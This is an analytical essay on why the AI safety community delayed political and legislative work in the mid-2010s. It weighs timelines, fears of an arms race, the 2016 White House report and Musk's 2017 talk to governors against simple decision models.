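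Strategists were too uncertain about which policies would help or harm to be ready to draft a bill. In a footnote, Flynn wrote that he had heard thoughtful people argue that government regulation, openness and drawing wide attention to AI might all be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. He found these arguments very counter-intuitive and described them as tentative, made while exploring the possibilities.

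Flynn thought the community might have only "a very narrow window of time" in which to mobilise a large number of talented people, depending on how soon AI arrived and how long the research took. He therefore thought most people who wanted to help should prepare, so that a large group would be ready to act once somebody worked out what they should do. He recommended graduate school, stronger CVs and positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, and he listed lobbying and party politics among the useful careers.

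The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed" with no explanation, so it isn't clear whether Flynn changed his mind about the order of research and policy or just considers the advice out of date.

### What readers objected in 2017

Several readers challenged the plan in the comments under Flynn's post. One said that the time for effective action in some policy areas might be as short as one to five years, so the community might not be able to wait for the research to finish. The reader also doubted that the research would ever finish. Trying to foresee every pitfall of a policy might be hopeless, the reader argued, and it could be better to try something, see what happened and correct it.

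This objection does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Even if transformative AI came in 2060, a government might settle its approach to AI in 2019, and the chance to influence it would be gone. Flynn's plan was also slow. Someone who started a doctorate in 2017 on his advice would probably have finished after a five-year window had closed.

Another reader, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, gave the most detailed reply. The reader agreed that there was a consensus against premature action, which supports Flynn's account, but thought it deserved more scrutiny. The reader argued that if early choices are hard to reverse, leaving them to other people is dangerous too. China had published a national AI strategy that summer, the Russian president had spoken that month about AI's strategic importance, and Washington think tanks were hiring AI specialists. Politicians would make policy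 whether or not the community took part, and early advisers would gain influence that latecomers would lack. Early mistakes might also do less damage than late ones, at least where they could be undone. The reader did not call for immediate action, but wanted the community to decide how much uncertainty it was willing to accept.

A third commenter doubted that clever generalists could work out a strategy from first principles. The commenter had experience of the medical establishment and predicted that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. The commenter saw governments and companies as similarly complicated, so people might learn more by working inside them on less important issues. Someone who helped write rules for self-driving cars in 2017, for instance, would have learned how rules get written. The commenter agreed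 with Flynn about careers but not about where the knowledge would come from.

These comments show that the main objections to waiting were available in 2017, on the same web page as the case for waiting, but not that the objections were right. None of the readers named a law the community should have supported, though one suggested building international links between researchers.

### Was there really nothing to ask for?

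Flynn himself thought there were three or perhaps four things to recommend to governments:

- fund safety research
- commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good
- avoid arms races
- more tentatively, set up joint international research projects in neutral countries.

The second and third are aims more than policies, since a legislature can't simply vote to avoid an arms race. A legislature can act on the first, research funding, and many scientific fields lobby for it every year. The funding would also have been easy to reverse. The main risk was probably that officials would spend the money on the wrong work, or on work labeled as safety that made AI more capable.

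The fourth idea was more specific, and Brundage replied in a note that a big new project might leak information and make AI more political than was desirable. He suggested that governments could instead give money and hardware to existing developers who allowed inspections, but he saw disadvantages in that too. He thought detailed proposals were unlikely to be robust while so much was unknown.

"We don't know what to ask for" was therefore true of laws on very advanced AI, but not of research funding. This uncertainty also resulted partly from the community's own choices. In 2017 Brundage had two ideas, inspections in return for subsidies and the safety monitoring he had described to Wiblin. Somebody could have turned these into draft legislation without lobbying for it, which would have given lawyers and officials something to criticise. Flynn expected proposals to emerge at the end of the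 research, but people often discover what they need to find out by trying to write a proposal.

### Arms races and lone mistakes

Fear of an arms race was a separate reason for silence. Persuading a government that advanced AI is dangerous means persuading it that the technology is powerful, and a government that believes this may want to build it first. Flynn thought it was much easier to start such a race than to stop one. Two LessWrong users, habryka and OliviaJ, discussed similar worries in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, after the public statements of 2023. OliviaJ had worked on AI policy in Washington. One of the two disliked asking people to keep quiet for the sake of the field's reputation, but leaned towards accepting silence when the fear was that governments would speed up AI.

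The fear was reasonable for some messages and much less so for others. A speech about machines that could decide a war might well attract generals, but a request for safety research probably would not. The fear also became less reasonable as governments grew interested in AI for their own reasons. Once China had a national AI strategy, a few dozen people in Oxford and California could not keep AI off the agenda by staying silent, and the commenter with the inside view argued that it was better for officials to hear about it first as a safety problem than as a military advantage.

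Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, had described another danger, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that an action would do harm, that each of *n* groups could take it alone, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If the groups judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of error, there is a 64% chance that at least one errs. The harmful action will probably happen even if every group is quite careful, because only the most optimistic group has to take it.

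The curse applies best to steps that one group can take alone and nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. A public campaign that made politicians see AI as a weapon might qualify. The curse applies less well to a bill, because a majority has to vote for it and opponents can block or amend it. The usual remedy is for groups to consult each other before acting, which does not require them all to stay quiet. This would have been easy in such a small field. It is hard to tell how much this reasoning influenced decisions about politics, since neither Flynn's post nor Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms, published a few weeks later, mentions the curse.

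### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the community's best-known argument about warning signs in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real participants, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

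Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm and takes the calm of the others as a sign of safety. He argues that a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. The alarm adds little information, since smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

He argues that advanced AI will never produce such a moment, partly because even inventors don't see a breakthrough coming until very late. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

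Yudkowsky also describes a conference where eminent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky thought this forecaster should be getting nervous by late 2017, but the forecast seems to have held up, since GPT-2's record score in February 2019 was well below 80%. Even so, the story is good evidence that confident claims that AGI was far off did not rest on detailed predictions.

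In the essay, Yudkowsky criticized researchers who wanted to put off alignment work until AGI was closer. He advised acting early but didn't discuss lobbying. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that if people knew aliens would land in 30 years, they would start thinking about it now. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted the essay with a passage warning readers what would happen if they let uncertainty stop them from acting. Taken at face value, this was an argument against any kind of waiting, including Flynn's.

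### Why the essay made governments look hopeless

Yudkowsky also gave a reason in the essay for pessimism about governments, which he called the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects all of each person's bank accounts with a single nine-digit number. If thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, the country will not then adopt good security, because a country able to respond well would not have used such a system. He applied the same reasoning to governments and other institutions that were failing to take AI risk seriously. If they dismissed the problem when AGI seemed 30 years away, he expected them to handle it badly when an uncertain sign suggested it was five years away.

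Somebody who believed both parts of Yudkowsky's essay would see little point in preparing for politics, because no event would convince officials that the time had come, and if one did they would probably respond foolishly. Flynn's reason for holding back conflicts with this, since Flynn was keeping people in reserve for a moment when policy could move quickly. Yudkowsky's argument implied that such a moment was unlikely to come or to do much good, so members of the community could reach the same restraint from opposite expectations about the future.

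The law of continued failure has some truth in it, but Yudkowsky supports it with an illustration rather than a record of how governments have responded to shocks. In 1962, for example, the US Congress greatly tightened drug testing after thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad. Yudkowsky could reply that the American regulator had already kept the drug off the market, and so was one of the mostly competent institutions that he thought could improve. But the law would then be harder to apply, because a strategist would have to know in advance which parts of a government were competent enough to learn.

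Some members also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would quickly go from roughly its present abilities to far beyond human ones. Yudkowsky gave significant weight to a future in which outsiders saw little until a secret project had succeeded, much as most people learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima. If AI arrived that way, there would be no public debate beforehand for a prepared official to win. But a fast takeoff is a better argument for early political work than against it, because rules would have to be in place beforehand to help. It supports restraint only for someone who already thinks governments would do more harm than good.

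Strategists also disagreed about how fast takeoff would be. In a note to Flynn's post, Ben Garfinkel contrasted steady improvement, like that of industrial technology, with a sudden jump, and thought something in between was more likely. He wrote that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler had emphasised different visions and struggled even to explain them to one another. He wanted a list of scenarios so that people could say which policies would help in each, but wrote that the field was "not there yet". A strategist who ruled out politics because takeoff would be fast was therefore relying on a disputed assumption.

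Katja Grace (2021) answered the fire alarm essay more than a year before ChatGPT. She agreed with about half of it but thought it misunderstood how people escape danger. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people with calm companions stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. Ten people died in the restaurant of a British Woolworths store in a 1979 fire, some apparently because they did not want to leave before paying. If fire alarms work so badly, the lack of an equivalent for AI matters less.

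In Grace's model, embarrassment delays people but does not stop them from acting. Evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few brave people speak early and make it easier for others to do the same. She did not predict an event like ChatGPT and said she was agnostic about whether an alarm would come. Her argument rested on how people respond to ordinary dangers, which anyone could have examined in 2017.

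### What strategists remembered later

After ChatGPT came out, a LessWrong user who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 described which parts of that view had been wrong. The user had believed, evidently because of Yudkowsky's essay, that nothing would alarm people much before the end. But a good number of people found the new systems alarming, and that "really changed the landscape". The user resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where clear models did not back it up.

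The same user still held the other half of the old view. The main objection had been that no known policy seemed to help, and that many effective altruists were seeking positions of power without admitting to themselves that they had no ideas to carry out once they got there. The user had more respect for people who knew they were carrying out half of a plan and hoped somebody else would supply the policies. That fairly describes Flynn's advice and makes explicit that the policies were missing from it.

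This recollection is better evidence than most because its author admits an error and gives a reason for restraint that matches what Flynn wrote in 2017. But it is one person's account, and another participant in the discussion remembered things differently, saying that he and others had told the pessimists before ChatGPT that they were too gloomy about governance.

Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky's prediction has not failed. He said there would be no unmistakable sign that everyone accepted, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. But some readers took a broader lesson from the essay, that public and political attitudes would hardly move until it was too late, and that lesson turned out to be wrong.

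Recollections also emphasize the fear of looking foolish more than the documents of 2017 do. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a conversation between habryka and OliviaJ, one speaker recalls that governance people were usually the loudest in urging others not to talk so much about extinction in public, engage with the media or approach powerful people. They worried that doing so "would make us look like clowns" and spoil later chances. This speaker thinks the community could perhaps have spoken out at least a year earlier, but also takes seriously the possibility that anyone who tried before ChatGPT would have been ridiculed. The conversation is about roughly the previous five years, so it covers the end of the period better than the beginning.

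AI Impacts had already noted in 2017 that organisations were being cautious in public, so people did have this fear at the time. It was hard to test, because people who keep quiet to avoid ridicule never learn how much they would have faced. The evidence in the dialogue is weak. It consists of a second-hand report that a congressional office took somebody less seriously for mentioning extinction, and warnings from other staffers who gave no specific cases.

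### Long timelines or no proposals?

The documents suggest that the community held back more because it didn't know what to ask for than because it believed AI was far away. If Flynn had learned in 2017 that transformative AI would arrive in 2030, he would have been in more of a hurry, but he still would not have known whether to ask for strict liability or a national laboratory. If he had instead kept his uncertain timeline but found a law he was confident would help, he would have had little reason to hold it back, since by his own account policy work was on hold for lack of a clear direction.

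Open Philanthropy also considered a 10% chance of early AI enough reason to make the risk a priority, but it chose to fund research and advisers instead of campaigns. The LessWrong user who remembered being pessimistic gave the lack of useful policies as the main objection and did not mention AI being far off.

These are the views of people who worked on AI strategy professionally. Other members of the community may have relied more on the mid-century dates in the surveys. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 and looked no further would have had little reason to write about it, so the written record probably understates how much timelines mattered.

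Timelines also mattered indirectly, because they made waiting seem acceptable. Flynn's plan needed years for research and more years for people to rise to positions of influence. It could work only if governments stayed open to advice for that long, and they might have stopped listening well before anyone built advanced AI. Karnofsky gave a probability for the arrival of transformative AI, but neither he nor Flynn gave one for how soon the chance to shape policy would end.

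## Did long timelines justify waiting?

By 2015, two researchers at FHI had published arguments about when to work on distant risks. Both arguments show that a forecast that advanced AI will probably arrive around 2060 is not enough to justify putting off political work.

### Which work is best done early?

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk" for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He asked which kinds of work against existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run future, are worth more when people do them early. His main reason to delay is that it is harder to see what would help when a danger is further off, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary researchers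 would have solved it anyway, or that regulating AI research was more important.

Ord also gave four reasons to start early. A movement heading the wrong way gains more by turning sooner. People who acquire skills and influence early have longer to use them. Recruiting compounds, so an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to proceed in stages, although Ord was least certain about this reason. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

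Ord took his dates from the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so he assumed most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He still listed political influence among the resources to build early, along with money and advocates, because people can use them for whatever proves important. On his reasoning, long timelines were a reason to delay detailed proposals but not to delay building political influence.

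### Planning for early and late arrival

One reader of Ord's essay pointed out that AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and that early work would make up a larger share of the total if it came in 10. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this thought into a model. He compared work that helps if AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes 20 to 70 years from now. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra person makes more difference. In simplified form,

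value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = (*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ),

where *s* stands for soon and *l* for later. Here *p* is the chance of each case, *n* is how well people today can judge what would help, and *r* is the total work each problem will have received by the time somebody needs the answer.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI to estimate the three ratios. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So although they thought late arrival was more than four times as likely as early arrival, extra work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable. A second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, gave 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

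These numbers are very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt drew only modest conclusions, mainly that neither case was several orders of magnitude more important than the other and that the community might be neglecting early arrival. The model covers safety research, which he assumed could be wasted but not do harm. A political campaign can do harm, so his result doesn't directly apply to one.

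The estimates are also evidence of what people at the centre of the community believed. For someone who assumes that AI will come within 70 years, a ratio of 0.22 means about an 18% chance that it comes within 20. Funders were interested in the question too. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to study how uncertainty should affect decisions about AI safety.

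Cotton-Barratt noticed a reason why people might avoid work on early arrival even when it was worthwhile. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of coming soon. In most of the cases where it doesn't, hindsight bias will make the chance seem to have been practically zero and 20 years of preparation seem wasted, which favours restraint.

### How long does preparation take?

Yudkowsky had borrowed the comparison with an alien landing from Stuart Russell, who gave a similar example in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. If people detected an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, Russell argued, they would not wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because they could not know in advance how long it would take.

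The asteroid example shows that a strategist has to subtract preparation time from the arrival date. It doesn't show what anyone should have done about AI, which is a much less clear problem than an asteroid on a known path. Suppose that a good law takes ten years to prepare and pass. On the 2016 figures from Grace and colleagues, a strategist content with an even chance of being ready could have waited until 2051 to start, while one who wanted a 90% chance needed to start by 2015.

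The economist Robin Hanson made the best contemporary case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that by waiting, people would know more and have more saved resources to spend on the problem. He compared building a field too early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He also feared that years of public worry would lead people to dismiss the danger by the time it became acute.

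Hanson's case for waiting depended on gradual progress as well as a late date. If AI could appear all at once, he said, an average wait of two centuries would mean a half-percent chance every year, which he called "pretty high" and a reason to do something. He was willing to wait because innovation usually comes in many small steps, so he expected to see concrete problems in time to deal with them. In his blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he asked why people who shared this expectation still thought early work was especially valuable.

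Most AI researchers probably shared Hanson's expectation of gradual progress. The median respondent in the 2016 survey gave only a 10% chance that AI would vastly outperform humans at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. But gradual progress is less reassuring for politics than for engineering. Engineers can begin testing a system once it exists, whereas a legislature may need years to act, and by then companies may have built their business on the absence of rules. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a LessWrong post replying to Hanson, argued that AI could gain control of the economy slowly by machine standards but still too quickly for people to respond. One commenter, who thought AGI was still far off, agreed that a few people should keep track of the problem but objected to anything much larger.

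### A rule for acting now

Both sides were weighing the chance of early arrival against costs and possible harm. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Act now if

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*D* > *C* + *qH*.

- *p* is the chance that AI comes early.
- *B* is the value of the work if AI comes early.
- *D* is its value if AI comes later.
- *C* is its cost, including whatever else the same people and money would have achieved.
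- *q* is the chance that it backfires.
- *H* is the harm if it does.

If a public campaign for laws on advanced AI had started in 2016, *p* would have been 0.10, that year's survey estimate of the chance of HLMI within nine years. The other values are invented to make the arithmetic easy: *B* = 100, *D* = 10, *C* = 5 and *H* = 100. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 10 = 19. Subtracting *C* leaves 14, so the campaign would be worthwhile if 100*q* were less than 14, which means a chance of backfire below 14%.

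A critic who looks back and treats early arrival as certain sets *p* to 1 but leaves the campaign and its risks unchanged. The benefit rises to 100, and the campaign is worth running unless the chance of backfire is 95% or more. On these numbers, a strategist who put that chance at 30% would have been right to reject the campaign in 2016, but the critic would think the decision an obvious blunder.

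Setting *p* to 1 is also inaccurate, since no machine met the survey's definition of HLMI by 2025. But AI impressive enough to make governments pay attention did arrive early. For political work, the more useful *p* would be the chance that the decisive years for policy fell within the next decade, which could have been well above 10%.

Hindsight can also hide some of the harm a campaign could have done. In the rule, backfire is equally likely whether AI comes early or late, but a campaign can lose its reputation by raising a false alarm, as Hanson feared, only if AI comes late. A critic who assumes AI comes early therefore leaves out a risk that a strategist in 2016 had to count.

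### Quiet preparation

Political work doesn't have to be public. People can draft bills, train staff for government posts and work out which objections a law would meet without asking voters or legislators for anything. This preparation achieves less than a successful campaign if AI comes early, but it is cheaper and does less damage when it goes wrong, because a bad draft can be left unpublished.

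If *B* = 50, *D* = 10, *C* = 2 and *H* = 10, with *p* still at 0.10, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 10 = 14. Cost and harm together cannot exceed 12, so preparation is worthwhile even if it is certain to backfire.

If a campaign and preparation are equally likely to backfire, the campaign is the better choice only when that chance is below about 2%. With *p* set to 1, the threshold rises to about 52%. Hindsight therefore makes a campaign look like the obvious choice when preparation was the better bet.

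This result depends on preparation doing little harm. Open Philanthropy worried that even a think tank might make things worse by drawing officials' attention to AI. If preparation could do as much harm as a campaign (*H* = 100), it would be worthwhile only if the chance of backfire were below 12%. The lower value of *H* is reasonable for private drafting but harder to justify for briefing officials.

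### What survives when the numbers change?

Most of the values are invented, so only conclusions that hold when those values change are worth keeping. Each row below changes only the values it names.

| Change to the example | Campaign pays if the chance of backfire is below | Preparation pays if the chance of backfire is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Always pays |
| Early arrival has a 15% chance | 18.5% | Always pays |
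| Early arrival has a 1% chance | 5.9% | 84% |
| Early arrival is impossible | 5% | 80% |
| Harm is three times as large | 4.7% | 40% |
| Cost is three times as high | 4% | 80% |
| Work is worthless if AI comes late | 5% | 30% |
| Early arrival has a 1% chance and work is worthless if AI comes late | Never pays | Never pays |

The case for preparation fails only when several assumptions are unfavorable at once, as in the last row. The case for a campaign is more fragile, because ordinary changes to the assumptions lower the threshold to about 5%. Whether a campaign was worth trying therefore depends mostly on how likely it was to backfire, which is a question about politics rather than AI timelines.

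Even if AI were certain to come late (*p* = 0), early preparation would still be worthwhile unless it was very likely to backfire, because it would keep some of its value until then. Someone who defends waiting therefore has to argue that early work would have been useless later, too expensive, or dangerous, and a median date of 2060 doesn't show any of these.

### Were the probabilities too soft to use?

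A defender of restraint could reply that the 10% figure was too shaky to act on. The same survey also produced a median of 1% within ten years, and respondents asked about the full automation of labour didn't give it a 10% chance until 20 years out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave higher figures. In an interview quoted in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within ten years and about 35% within 20. He described the arguments on all sides as "really quite shaky". The commenter who thought AGI was nowhere near called such numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them.

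Moving from 15% to 1%, as in the second and third rows of the table, lowers the threshold for a campaign from 18.5% to 5.9%, which could easily change the decision. Preparation remains worthwhile on any plausible estimate of backfire. The uncertainty of the forecasts was therefore a good reason to be cautious about campaigning, but not to neglect preparation.

A strategist who ignores a 10% chance because it is uncertain is in effect treating it as zero, an estimate with less support than 10%. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wrote this long after the decisions in question, but his reasoning doesn't depend on anything that happened after 2016. Strategists could also have tried to improve the estimates. Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2015 that this might be easy,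 because few people had worked on them.

### Would early work have gone stale?

Some early political work would have become outdated. A bill written in 2016 might have dealt with game-playing programs and robots and missed the language models that came later. Ord now advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less excited about plans that depend on details of the present. He described the same problem, nearsightedness about the future, in 2014.

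People's skills and contacts stay useful longer than a draft bill does. Someone who learned in 2016 how a committee amends a bill could have used that knowledge in 2023, whatever the technology looked like. Writing even a useless first bill could have taught people what they still needed to find out. A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay made the same argument for early research.

The opposite danger is that preparation takes too long. A new civil servant may need a decade to gain any influence. But slow work keeps most of its value if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive before the work has an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book that takes about five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. With a 10% chance of arrival within nine years, a nine-year project started in 2016 would have kept about 90%.

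People also can't always postpone slow work without loss. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who can later move up to more influential posts. This work is most valuable when AI comes late, but only if somebody starts it early. A strategist who expected AI in 2060 therefore had more reason to invest in such careers than one who expected it sooner.

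### Rival uses of money and people

Technical research also needed staff and funding, and the community was so small that losing one good researcher to politics might have noticeably reduced its capacity for alignment research. The rule includes this loss in *C*, which may have been large in those years.

A strategist could also reasonably have preferred to spend on recruitment first and lobby later with several times the staff. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, which over nine years would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. But this is an argument for active recruitment, since a community that waits does not grow on its own.

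A funder can save money for a later campaign, but, as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* pointed out in reply to Hanson, researchers cannot save up years of their working lives. The post added that saved money might achieve little later, when warning signs would be clearer and many other funders would have joined. If skilled people are scarce, funders do better to spend early on training them.

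Much of the work would have suited people, such as lawyers hired to draft a liability bill, who would probably not otherwise have done alignment research. A shortage of managers may have been the tighter limit. Somebody would have had to supervise the lawyers, and in 2017 FHI alone was trying to fill four operations posts, according to *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. This objection was strongest in the first few years. By January 2019, when Open Philanthropy could afford to launch CSET, lack of money was no longer a good reason not to do a small drafting project.

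### When is waiting an option?

Economists have a more formal argument for delay. When a decision is hard to reverse and its payoff is uncertain, being able to wait and learn is valuable, and economists call this option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, traces the idea to work from 1986 and to a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, so strategists in 2016 could have used it. The idea supports the worry that a bad early law would be hard to undo.

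The rule can also include the option value of waiting. Let *W* be the gain from choosing a policy later with better knowledge, which an early campaign would give up. Let *r* be the chance that the community can still use that knowledge then. Waiting helps only if AI comes late, so the right-hand side of the rule grows by (1 − *p*)*rW*. Suppose that *W* = 20 in the campaign example. If *r* is 1, waiting is better even when the campaign cannot backfire. If *r* is 0.5, the campaign is better when the chance of backfire is below 5%. If *r* is zero, waiting has no option value and the threshold returns to 14%.

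A defender of restraint therefore needs *r* to be high. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a 2004 warning that the chance to decide later counts as an option only if someone has a credible right to use it and a real decision to make when the time comes. A company that runs a small trial of AI learns something and can still delay the main investment, while one that simply waits keeps its flexibility but doesn't become any more able to use the technology. The community's equivalent of a trial was quiet preparation. Without trained people, drafts and contacts, it might have known more about AI when the time came to act but been unable to use that knowledge.

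Delay can also cause irreversible harm. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) explains that research on environmental policy has long weighed the money a government spends on a regulation, which it cannot recover, against the damage done while it waits, which it cannot always repair. Flynn worried mainly about bad laws that would be hard to reverse, but one of his readers had pointed out that leaving the early choices to other people is dangerous too.

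Which loss matters more depends partly on how fast people are learning. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be the best climate policy when knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly. The case for early action is stronger when learning is slow and a sudden tipping point is possible. In 2017 the community was learning slowly about policy, because very few people could do the research that Flynn thought had to come first. Drafting bills and training staff would have sped up learning and raised *r*, so anyone who wanted to wait to keep options open had good reason to fund both.

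## Would earlier political work have achieved anything?

Whether early action was worth its risks depends on what would have happened if the AI safety community had taken it. Historians and political scientists have long argued about how to answer such counterfactual questions without inventing a past that suits the argument.

### How to test a what-if

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who studied world politics, proposed six rules for judging claims about what might have been. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through them one by one. In plain words, they are:

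1. Say exactly what changes and what result should follow.
2. Spell out the steps in between, and check that they don't contradict each other or the change itself.
3. Alter as few known facts as possible.
4. Use steps that fit well-established theory.
5. Use steps that fit well-established statistics.
6. Check whether the same reasoning makes correct predictions about real cases.

The third rule favours small changes to history. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the example of the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which could easily have failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed too many other things for anyone to trace democracy's effect on the Cold War.

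Levy also prefers short chains of events, because the probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose that campaigners in 2016 had to get a bill introduced, get it passed, keep it through a change of government and see it applied to language models. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous steps had succeeded, the whole chain would have a 6% chance. At 80% a step, it would have a 41% chance.

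It is easy to break the second rule without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways, the American economy would have developed other technologies, including the car. Jon Elster objected that an economy able to build cars could also have built railways. There is a similar problem with the idea that Congress might have passed a strong AI law in 2016 because it had realised how powerful AI would become. The evidence that convinced Congress would probably have convinced investors and generals too, who might have sped up AI development.

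Levy adds that a different choice is not a small change to history if people rejected it because they lacked the resources, expected it to do more harm than good or feared a political backlash. The AI safety community had all three reasons for avoiding a public campaign. Whether or not those reasons were good, a critic who imagines a campaign in 2016 has to imagine a rather different community running it, which makes the result harder to predict.

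### What the White House heard in 2016

In 2016 the White House science office asked for advice on AI. It helped run five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a written request for information. The outcome was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016).

The council concluded that the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the best policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fear was justified. The government should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund research on the longer-term ones. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match the full range of human intelligence within 20 years.

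The council and the community may not have disagreed much about timing. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more that May, and many people would call a 10% chance very unlikely. They disagreed more about what a small chance required. To answer the council, somebody had to name a policy that was worth adopting soon if the fear was justified but not otherwise.

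The safety groups did not do this in the extracts that MIRI published in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Bostrom, writing for FHI, listed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system. FLI asked for more research funding. MIRI recommended technical research and, in the long term, incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. It also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", citing experts' uncertainty about the future and the good that AI research could do.

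Other respondents wanted the government to ignore the subject. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The main American society of AI researchers wrote that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. But it also said that research on making AI safer was urgently needed and deserved funding. Some sceptics would therefore have supported a push for safety research, but even MIRI would not have backed binding rules.

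MIRI called the outcome "very promising" and thought the recommendations on general AI were reasonable. The White House episode is good evidence of what officials believed in 2016, but weak evidence of what they would have done under pressure, because the people most worried about advanced AI did not ask them for much.

One outsider, Hibbard (2016), asked for more in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to support that right by trying to detect powerful systems much as it detects nuclear weapons. Academic opinion was probably closer to that of Bundy (2017), who thought the council "wisely ignores" the idea that machines might supplant people, in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*.

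President Obama discussed the same fears in *Wired* that autumn. In extracts posted by the Future of Humanity Institute, he told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" but to worry about hackers instead. He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. But MIRI quotes him as seeing "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. He thought it might be three to five decades away, if it came at all, and that future generations could see it coming and work out what to do.

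### Elon Musk asks for regulation

The closest thing to a test of a public campaign was Elon Musk's talk to the National Governors Association on 15 July 2017. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and said that regulators should act before disaster struck. He argued that companies had to race or their competitors would crush them, so only a regulator could make them all slow down.

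CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that two governors, Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Doug Ducey, pressed Musk for specifics. In *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, Hagemann (2017) quotes Ducey as saying he still did not understand what type of regulation Musk wanted "beyond slow down". Musk answered that the government should first set up an agency to understand the situation, then make rules to protect the public.

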